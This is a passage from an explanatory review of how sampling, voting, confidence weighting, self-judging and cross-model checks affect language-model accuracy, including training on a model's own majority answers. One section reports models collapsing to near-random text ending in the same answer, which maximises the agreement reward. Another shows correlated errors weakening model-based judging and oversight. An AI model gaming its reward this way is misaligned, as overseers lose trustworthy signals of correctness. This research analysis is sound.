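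On average over nine models and four sets of questions, this weighted vote with ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote with 18.6. When both methods used ten samples, weighting improved accuracy by only a relative 1.1%, which would take a model from 70% to about 70.8%. Plain voting improves so slowly at that point that it needs many more samples to achieve the same small gain.

The weights helped only a little because the model was not very good at comparing its own answers. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it gave the right one higher confidence 62.3% of the time. With the best-calibrated score, which was just 0 or 1, that figure fell to 52.2%, and this score saved the fewest samples. A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for weighting votes. If it is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one, all the votes on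 any one question have equal weight.

#### Discarding the unsure samples

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measured confidence from the token probabilities instead. At each step they took minus the average logarithm of the probabilities of the most likely few tokens. This is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the runners-up then have very little. They drew 512 samples per problem and tried both weighting the votes and keeping only the tenth of the samples with the most confident endings. These are some of their results:

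| Model and contest | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Top tenth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting samples by their average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in all 14 combinations of model and test. Keeping only the most confident tenth of samples raised accuracy in 11 combinations and lowered it in three. The largest gain was on HMMT 2025, which has 30 problems, and amounts to about four of them. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence on wrong answers. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) plotted the same kind of confidence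 over the course of right and wrong chains, and the curves often overlapped heavily.

#### 280 comparisons

The strongest evidence against weighting comes from Althoubi, who tested seven weighting methods on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. Six methods each used one signal, such as token entropy, the length of the chain or the model's check of its own answer, and the seventh combined all six signals.

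With 280 comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. Althoubi therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. None of the 280 showed a significant improvement over plain voting, and only five passed the usual 5% threshold without the correction. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, so most tests had almost no differences to measure, and the low count of five isn't additional evidence against weighting. Where the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time.

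These results are consistent with the small average gain that Taubenfeld and colleagues found. Althoubi's weighted votes were also slightly better on average, by 0.15 points on the largest benchmark. A gain of that size can be real but too small to detect in any single comparison, or to matter much to a user. Althoubi didn't test discarding samples, so these results are not evidence against the larger gains from keeping only the top tenth.

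Higher confidence can also be evidence against an answer. When Althoubi fitted the combined method to Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer token counted in an answer's favor with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. This is consistent with Bahuguna's finding that an answer token can have a probability near 1 whether or not the answer is right. The combined method also ranked answers no better than plain agreement did on the four benchmarks not used to fit it.

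### Asking the model to judge its own answers

A model can also reread its full solutions, which contain much more than the final answers that a vote counts. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions per problem and check each one many times, then scored each solution by its average verdict. If several scores were within 0.05 of the best, the model compared those solutions in pairs.

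| Correct answers | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Best of 200 by self-judging | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution scored 98%, while the solutions that answered 1 averaged 36%. The next-highest-scoring answer, which 11 solutions gave, averaged 76%.

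This is consistent with the limit on what samples can reveal, because checking is a new computation with a new prompt, and a model may recognize a sound proof that it seldom writes. Comparing solutions helped because a disagreement between two of them shows where an error might be. But the method took thousands of extra calls per problem, and each figure comes from one run of a model that is now old. Ma and Zhang found a much smaller gain with newer models, 0.1 points of accuracy. They had a model judge its five most common answers four times each, and replaced the top answer only if the model rejected it all four times and accepted one alternative all four times.

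#### Reasoning over all the candidates

Instead of scoring solutions one at a time, a model can read several together and write a new one. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, gave Qwen3-1.7B eight solutions to a problem and asked it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. They also trained a version of it for this task, rewarding it when the final answer was correct. These are averages over four contests of 30 problems each:

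| Source of the eight solutions | One sample | Vote | Untrained combiner | Trained combiner | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | 33.0% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 57.8% | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 7.9% | 12.4% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.9% |

The untrained combiner did about as well as a vote when the solutions were written with reasoning on. It clearly beat the vote in the last row, but the same model with reasoning on scored 33.0% in a single attempt without seeing any of those solutions.

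The trained combiner beat the vote on all four contests, by the most when few samples agreed on the most common answer. It needs no answer key in use, but it was trained on about 40,000 problems with known answers. When it was trained only on cases where the majority was wrong, it barely improved on the untrained combiner in two contests and did slightly worse in a third.

### The surprisingly popular rule

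In human crowds, asking people what they expect others to say can sometimes identify a minority that knows the truth. In a method Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, each person answers a question and predicts how the answers will split. The method then picks the answer that got more votes than people predicted.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) works through the standard example, which asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg, but also know most people will get it wrong, so they predict that 80% will say yes.

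| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% | 8% |
| Actual vote | 80% | 20% |
| Difference | −12 points | +12 points |

"No" is surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it although it lost the vote by four to one.

The rule depends on informed people who can foresee the majority's mistake. Samples from one model don't divide into informed and uninformed groups, since they all come from the same weights. If the model predicted its own answer distribution perfectly, its predictions would differ from the votes only by chance, and the rule's choice would depend only on that noise.

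Ai and colleagues also compare the rule with majority voting, using predictions calculated from how often different models' answers match. They prove that the correct answer's average lead is at least as large under majority voting. When one model gives an answer, the others are more likely to give it too, so the most popular answer has the highest predicted share and loses the most when the rule subtracts that share.

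### Five rules without a verifier

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule and four other rules on questions that a program can't easily check. They used five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters and drew 25 samples per question at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. The prompts asked for a one-word answer, either yes or no or true or false. Separate prompts asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and for a prediction of how language models would answer.

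The questions came from four sources: yes-or-no items from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions; BoolQ, which tests facts; Com2Sense, which tests common sense; and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training. Averaging the published results over the models at a temperature of 1 gives:

| | HLE (35 questions) | BoolQ (100) | Com2Sense (100) | Forecasts (100) |
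|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 20% | 72% | 64% | 51% |
| Majority vote | 19% | 74% | 46% | 50% |
| Most confident sample | 16% | 72% | 48% | 52% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 16% | 74% | 46% | 51% |
| Votes weighted by predicted popularity | 19% | 72% | 44% | 49% |
| Surprisingly popular | 19% | 74% | 50% | 50% |

No rule was consistently better than a single sample. But with 100 questions, the 95% intervals extend about nine points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate gain. The forecasts are also a weaker test than they seem, because if the models have no information about the outcomes, no rule can extract any from their answers.

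The Com2Sense results are hard to reconcile. GPT-OSS-20B was right in 62.5% of single samples but only 38.9% of majority votes. Both figures can be correct only if the right answer got at least 39% of the samples, on average, on the questions where it lost the vote. With votes that close, about a dozen of this model's majority answers should change from one set of 25 samples to the next, but only about six changed between the two temperatures across all the models on Com2Sense. The scoring may be responsible, since the software left unclear responses out of the votes and counted ties as "false".

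On HLE, reversing the surprisingly popular rule gave 80% accuracy. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the rule can favor wrong answers. But reversing almost any rule would give high accuracy on yes-or-no questions that models mostly get wrong.

#### Temperature and random strings

Across all four sets, the majority answer changed between the two temperatures for only 2.9% of the 1,575 question-model pairs. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that temperature doesn't make samples independent. The earlier rule for one-token answers predicts this low rate, so most of the changes probably occurred where the vote was close.

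They also tested whether different models agree on questions with no correct answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked models to choose A, B, C or D after each one. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35, and results were similar at temperatures of 0 and 1. Kappa already allows for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so the models must have been responding to the strings in similar ways. Shared facts therefore aren't the only source of agreement between models, though the test doesn't measure how much of their agreement on real questions has the same origin.

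#### Does voting need a verifier in mathematics?

Verifiers do not explain the published gains from voting in mathematics, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues claim that voting succeeds there because verifiers can filter out wrong answers. Wang and colleagues' original gains on grade-school problems came without a verifier. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the plain vote raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on HMMT 2025 from 78.9% to 92.9%. The reasoning models Althoubi tested gained an average of 9.2 points on AIME from votes over eight samples. In each case, the researchers used the correct answers only to score the result.

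The mode condition explains these gains better. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own measurements on MATH, the most common answer was right on 74% to 96% of problems, depending on the model. Plain voting also helped outside mathematics, raising DeepSeek-8B's score on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond from 62.8% to 72.5% in Fu and colleagues' tests. But finding a correct answer that the model seldom gives requires a verifier, such as a program's tests.

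### When a new answer replaces the majority

Any method that can correct a wrong majority answer can also replace a right one with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang therefore count the corrections, called rescues, separately from the new errors, called regressions. With R rescues and D regressions in N cases, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not affect accuracy.

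They started from a vote over 16 samples and obtained eight further answers. If enough of the eight agreed on a different answer, it replaced the majority's. The eight came from more samples of the same model, from Python programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, or from another model. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Source of the eight answers | 5 must agree | 6 | 7 | 8 |
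|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more samples | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Taking more samples from the same model rarely changed anything, as expected, since they come from the same distribution. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new samples repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time and agreed on a different answer only 4.5% of the time. In most other cases, the samples were too divided for any answer to reach five.

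Programs did better. Requiring six programs to agree instead of five cut regressions from 0.67 per 100 cases to zero, while reducing rescues only from 2.81 to 2.59. In a small comparison using GPT-OSS-20B, running the programs improved accuracy by 3.3 points, though this gain came from only five questions. Asking the model to predict the programs' output instead changed no answers.

Requiring more answers to agree made changes rarer but did not reliably improve them. When seven of eight answers from a more accurate model had to agree, 84% of the changes were rescues. When all eight had to agree, the share fell to 54%, though those changes involved only five questions.

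The large gains from a more accurate model are also less useful than they appear. A vote over 16 samples from DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 69.6%. The score rose to 83.6% when five matching answers out of eight from Qwen3-30B could replace the vote's answer. But a plain vote over the eight Qwen answers alone scored 84.0%.

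## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answers?

The methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can also use the majority answer as a training label in place of an answer key, which changes the answer distribution itself. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that will later test it. One round has four steps:

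1. The model answers an unlabeled question many times. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 samples.
2. The software takes the majority answer as the label.
3. Each sample that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and every other sample earns 0.
4. An update to the weights makes the rewarded samples more likely and the others less likely. Zuo and colleagues used 32 of the 64 samples for this step.

When the question comes up again, the label comes from a new majority vote over the updated model's samples, so it can change. The average reward over all the samples equals the share that match the majority answer, so this training raises agreement by design.

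### Gains without an answer key

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. These are some of their results for the accuracy of single samples:

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
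| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well as when it trained on the same questions with the real answers.

Some of the largest gains probably have little to do with mathematics. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so before this training, the model may often have run out of room before giving a readable answer. After training, it scored 73.0% on all of MATH-500. The instruction-tuned version scored 73.2% without this training and gained only 4.7 points from it.

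Those tests covered five small models and six benchmarks, and measured accuracy at the end of training instead of at its peak. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four. In the other three, training collapsed.

### How accuracy can rise without new evidence

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate what one round would do if the model trained on a fixed label for as long as possible. If the majority answer has probability p, its odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a fixed factor:

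new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

Here β is the weight of a penalty for drifting from the model at the start of the round. The other answers share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. Real training moves only part of the way toward this result in each round. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong majority grows just as a right one does.

Take the two earlier questions, the long multiplication and the cyclist's average speed, and suppose the odds double in each round:

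| Round | Multiplication, correct total | Cyclist, 20 km/h (wrong) | Cyclist, 15 km/h (correct) | Accuracy of one sample, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 46% | 67% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 63% | 80% | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 77% | 89% | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 93% | 97% | 2% | 48% |

A majority vote over many samples would get one of the two questions right before training and at every stage of it, an accuracy of 50%. Training raises the accuracy of a single sample from 30% towards that 50%.

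Hwang and Hwang (2026) ran an experiment much like this example in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* They chose 128 MATH-500 problems so that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Training raised the accuracy of single samples from 35.4% to 48.1% but didn't raise the accuracy of the majority vote.

#### Gains beyond the first vote

This calculation treats each question separately, so it can't explain every gain. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its average accuracy on a single sample ended more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of the untrained model's majority vote. The model uses the same weights for every question, so training on some questions can change its most probable answer to others.

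He et al. tested this with an extreme case. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems, nearly all of which had a wrong initial majority. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. The model can't have learned correct answers from these labels, so it must have learned something more general. They cite an analysis that attributes early gains of this kind to learning the expected output format, which would be consistent with this result.

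Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as the correct answers would have given. When the majority answer was wrong, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match it, so they correctly received zero reward.

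But an update can train the model toward a wrong answer even when a high share of the rewards are correct. When the label is wrong, every sample that matches it earns 1 and every correct sample earns 0. In the cyclist example, only the 20% of samples that give some other wrong speed receive the correct reward, which is 0.

### Collapse onto one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on much larger sets of problems and tested it on separate ones. At first its accuracy rose about as fast as in training with the correct answers, and it peaked at roughly double the untrained model's accuracy. In training on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, the peak came after 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer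 to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward because the samples always agree.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with majority voting and with four rewards based on the model's confidence. Adjusting the settings changed only when the fall happened, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps on DAPO. The number of training problems mattered more. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

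The one-question formula doesn't predict this, since each question should settle on its own majority answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a simplified model of N two-option questions, half of which initially favor each option. Every question has its own parameter, and all of them also share one, such as a general bias towards the first option. Each question's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared one gets a push from every question. With more questions, each one stays undecided for longer, which gives a chance imbalance in the shared parameter more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

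N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[0.096 / F(p)]), with F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here δ is the size of the chance imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence, and p is the initial probability of each question's preferred answer. F(p) is the average update from a vote of three samples, with a maximum of 0.096. With invented values of 0.01 for δ and 0.1 for λ, the limit is about 660 questions if p is 60%, but nearly 18,000 if p is 75%. If p is above 79%, a small imbalance shrinks and no number of questions causes collapse.

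In a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the mechanism. However, Ding's predictions for individual training runs underestimated how often collapse would occur.

#### Right majorities can be lost too

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual questions through training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions lost accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which was already reliably right on most of them before training. Yet Llama's overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Many of the 53.8% must therefore have lost only part of their accuracy. If they had all gone from right to wrong, as Lin and colleagues'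 description suggests, at most 46.2% of questions would have been right after training. In Bahuguna's votes, the average also rose despite losses on most questions.

Llama lost accuracy on some questions where the majority answer was correct at first. Among the questions on which it lost accuracy or stayed wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. A close vote can change by chance, which changes the label that the next update reinforces. Updates from other questions can also change the result.

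Lin and colleagues suggest watching the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. Measuring it requires no answer key, and it fell before accuracy did. But it also falls when votes settle on correct answers, so a developer can't tell from a low flip rate whether the votes have settled on correct or wrong answers.

### Attempts to prevent the damage

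Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early worked well. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers (1% of DAPO) was enough to find a good stopping point.
- Taking all the labels from the untrained model kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. The wrong labels remained, but the model could no longer change its labels to make agreement easier.
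- Training only on the third of the problems with the highest agreement delayed the collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with real answers.

Other methods change how the label or reward is chosen. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to a reward based on the current model's outputs for a single version of the question, so it either uses a second version or separates the reward from the model in training. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only under strict conditions, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the full distribution of answers, because a single label discards all information about minority answers.

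Lin and colleagues' method reduces rewards while a label is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips many updates once a disputed question has settled. Llama's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 29.2% with this method, compared with 24.1% with ordinary majority training. The two Qwen models' averages were two to three points higher than with ordinary majority training.

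Hwang and Hwang instead added a bonus for rare answers. Without it, between 66% and 79% of the eligible problems ended with at least 95% of their samples on one answer. With the bonus in the right place and at the right strength, at most 2% did. The chance that 32 samples included a correct answer was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it. But single samples were right 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it.

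None of these changes to the reward can reliably identify a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their simplified model, a bonus that treats all answers alike preserves the answers' ranking, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the most common one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check popular answers before rewarding them.

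### Agreement after training

Because the reward is the agreement share, training can make agreement much less useful for spotting errors. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on half of the questions, where it has a probability of 80%, and wrong on the other half, where it has a probability of 50%. Doubling the odds five times has this effect on sets of ten samples:

| | Before training | After training |
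|---|---|---|
| Probability of the majority answer, when right | 80% | 99.2% |
| Probability of the majority answer, when wrong | 50% | 97.0% |
| Ten samples unanimous, when right | 11% | 93% |
| Ten samples unanimous, when wrong | 0.1% | 74% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 1% | 44% |

The model still gives its right answers a slightly higher probability than its wrong ones, 99.2% compared with 97.0%, but ten samples can hardly show the difference. Training can improve accuracy even as it weakens this warning signal. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 10% on the questions with a wrong majority, single-sample accuracy over the whole set rises from 45% to about 50%. If it starts at 30%, accuracy falls from 55% to about 50%.

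In an extreme case, He and colleagues ran this training on 32 problems with wrong majority answers. Agreement approached 100% although none of the labels was correct.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that training a model on its own majority answers sharpens the answer distribution around its mode, which reduces the number of samples needed to certify the mode statistically. For the wrong answer to the cyclist question, three rounds of doubling would cut that number from about 120 to about eight.

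Majority training can also make it harder for a separate grading model to pick out a correct answer. Hwang and Hwang used such a model to select the best of 32 solutions to each problem. Its selection was correct 60.3% of the time before ordinary majority training and 52.6% afterward, even though single samples had become more accurate.

A developer who has measured the error rate at each level of agreement therefore needs to measure it again after such training, even if the questions stay the same.

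## How much more does another model or an outside check add?

A different model has its own weights, so it may correctly answer questions that the original model always gets wrong. How much its answer adds depends on how often both models are wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) combine these two rates by taking the questions that at least one model gets wrong and calculating the share on which both give the same wrong answer.

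### A tenth sample or a second model

Suppose model X answers 100 four-option questions nine times each. For each question, it gives the same answer all nine times, and 80 of the 100 answers are right. Suppose also that on every question it gives that answer 99% of the time. A tenth sample is then equally likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong, so agreement leaves the chance of being right at 80%.

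Models Y and Z now answer each question once. Both are right on 76 questions, but Z's errors overlap more with X's:

| | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 74 |
| Only X right | 12 | 6 |
| Only the other model right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| X is right, if the other model agrees | 92% | 82% |
| X is right, if the other model disagrees | 46% | 60% |

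By Tieman and Markou's measure, the overlap is 6 out of 32 questions (19%) for X and Y, and 16 out of 26 (62%) for X and Z. Agreement from Y is therefore much stronger evidence than a tenth sample, while agreement from Z is only slightly stronger. Disagreement from Y is a useful warning but not a reason to switch to Y's answer, because X is right on 12 of the 26 questions where they differ and Y on 8.

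Bayes' rule puts all such evidence on one scale:

new odds = old odds × P(agrees | X is right) / P(agrees | X is wrong)

The ratio is 1 for the tenth sample, 1.2 for Z and 2.8 for Y. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and agreement from Y raises those odds to about 11 to 1, or 92%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, compared errors within and between models on questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They put 529 such questions to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with reasoning modes off. Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models.

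By the earlier formula for effective votes, two answers from one model are worth 1.05 independent ones, and two answers from different models are worth 1.26. A tenth answer from the same model adds about 0.001 of an independent answer. The gain from adding other models also soon levels off, since 30 answers with a correlation of 0.59 are worth only 1.65 independent ones.

### How much do errors overlap in practice?

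*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

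Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so some overlap beyond random choice is expected even without shared training text. The figures therefore don't show that shared training text caused the overlap. But the overlap makes a vote count weaker evidence whatever its cause.

Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after accounting for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

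Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the options. In the example, it is 62% for either pair. X and Y agree on 74% of the questions, which gives a similarity of 0.31. X and Z agree on 90%, which gives 0.73. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

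Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. Question difficulty explained little of this rise, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't establish how similar current models' errors are.

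The overlap also affects models that judge other models, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would give itself. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the larger of two Qwen judges made errors more similar to a Gemma judge's than to the smaller Qwen judge's.

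These overlaps are compatible with Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6% for self-consistent errors shared by a Qwen and a Llama model, because the two use different denominators. Tan and colleagues' figure is a share of all the Qwen model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the Llama model got right, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. The two measures also differ in the example, where Y repeats 6 of X's 20 errors (30%) but gives the same answer as X on half of the questions that both get wrong.

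#### Predicting which models fail together

Tieman and Markou tried to predict the overlap without test questions. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a file compressor, which shortens repeated patterns. If two responses compress much better together than apart, they share structure. To remove the effect of length and of the characters used, they repeated the procedure after shuffling the contents of each response.

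Pairs of models with less shared structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when Tieman and Markou measured meaning with stronger models.

Even so, the prediction helped improve a vote slightly. Groups of five models that scored high on this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. They also gave 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6.

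### When a second model helps and when it hurts

A second model can expose errors about which the original model shows no doubt. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read an answer instead of writing its own. They measure its surprise at the n tokens of the answer:

surprise = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(token))

Here p is the probability that the second model gives each token. For a one-token answer, the surprise is 20 if that probability is 5% and 1.25 if it is 80%. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but the right year is 1941. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability.

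On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, this score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the original model's tokens. But when Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions with a supporting text, its own entropy did better, at 0.86 compared with 0.77 for the score from Qwen2.5-7B. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that semantic entropy and having the second model write its own answer both detect errors better, but take far more computation.

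Combining answers from several models works less well if some of the models are much weaker than the others. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, above the models' average of about 75% but below the best model's 90.5%. So taking the majority answer would be better, on average, than picking a model at random, but worse than using the best model if the user knew which it was.

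Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen blind guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time, so this figure alone does not support their conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same trade-off on estimation questions. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with repeated answers from each model alone. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, likewise found that combining several outputs of the best model often beat combining outputs of different models, because mixing models lowered the average quality of the outputs.

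#### Three Gemini runs and one Claude run

Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, compared voting with switching to a second model on questions about short video clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered each question three times at temperature zero. The answers still varied, which Saluru attributes to how the service processes video. When the three runs disagreed, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, using 24 still frames from the clip.

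| | Accuracy on 172 test questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini, three single runs | 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2% |
| Majority vote of the three runs | 77.4% |
| Claude's answer where the runs disagreed | 82.0% |

Saluru concludes that voting hurts because the runs make the same mistakes, but the measured loss is too small to show harm, and there is no sign of a benefit either. The vote scored less than one percentage point, or about two questions, below the runs' average of 78.3%. It also scored lower than two of the three runs, but a user can't know in advance which run will be best.

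The evidence for the second model is somewhat stronger. Saluru tried several variants on the test questions before choosing this one, which may have inflated its score. But the method also helped on a separate set of 1,001 questions, scoring 68.4% compared with 67.0% for the best Gemini run. Claude had different input from Gemini as well as different weights, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

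This method can't correct a wrong answer that all three runs give. On the larger set, the runs disagreed on 207 questions and the final system made 316 errors, so all three runs gave the same wrong answer on at least 109 questions.

### Why an outside check is different in kind

A language model's information about the truth comes from its training and its prompt, and so does a second model's. Running code, checking a proof, consulting a source or taking a measurement brings in new information about the question. Once a model's answer distribution is known, another sample from it adds nothing, but the result of an outside check still depends on the truth. Even if the model gives a wrong temperature with 99% probability, a working thermometer will show the right one.

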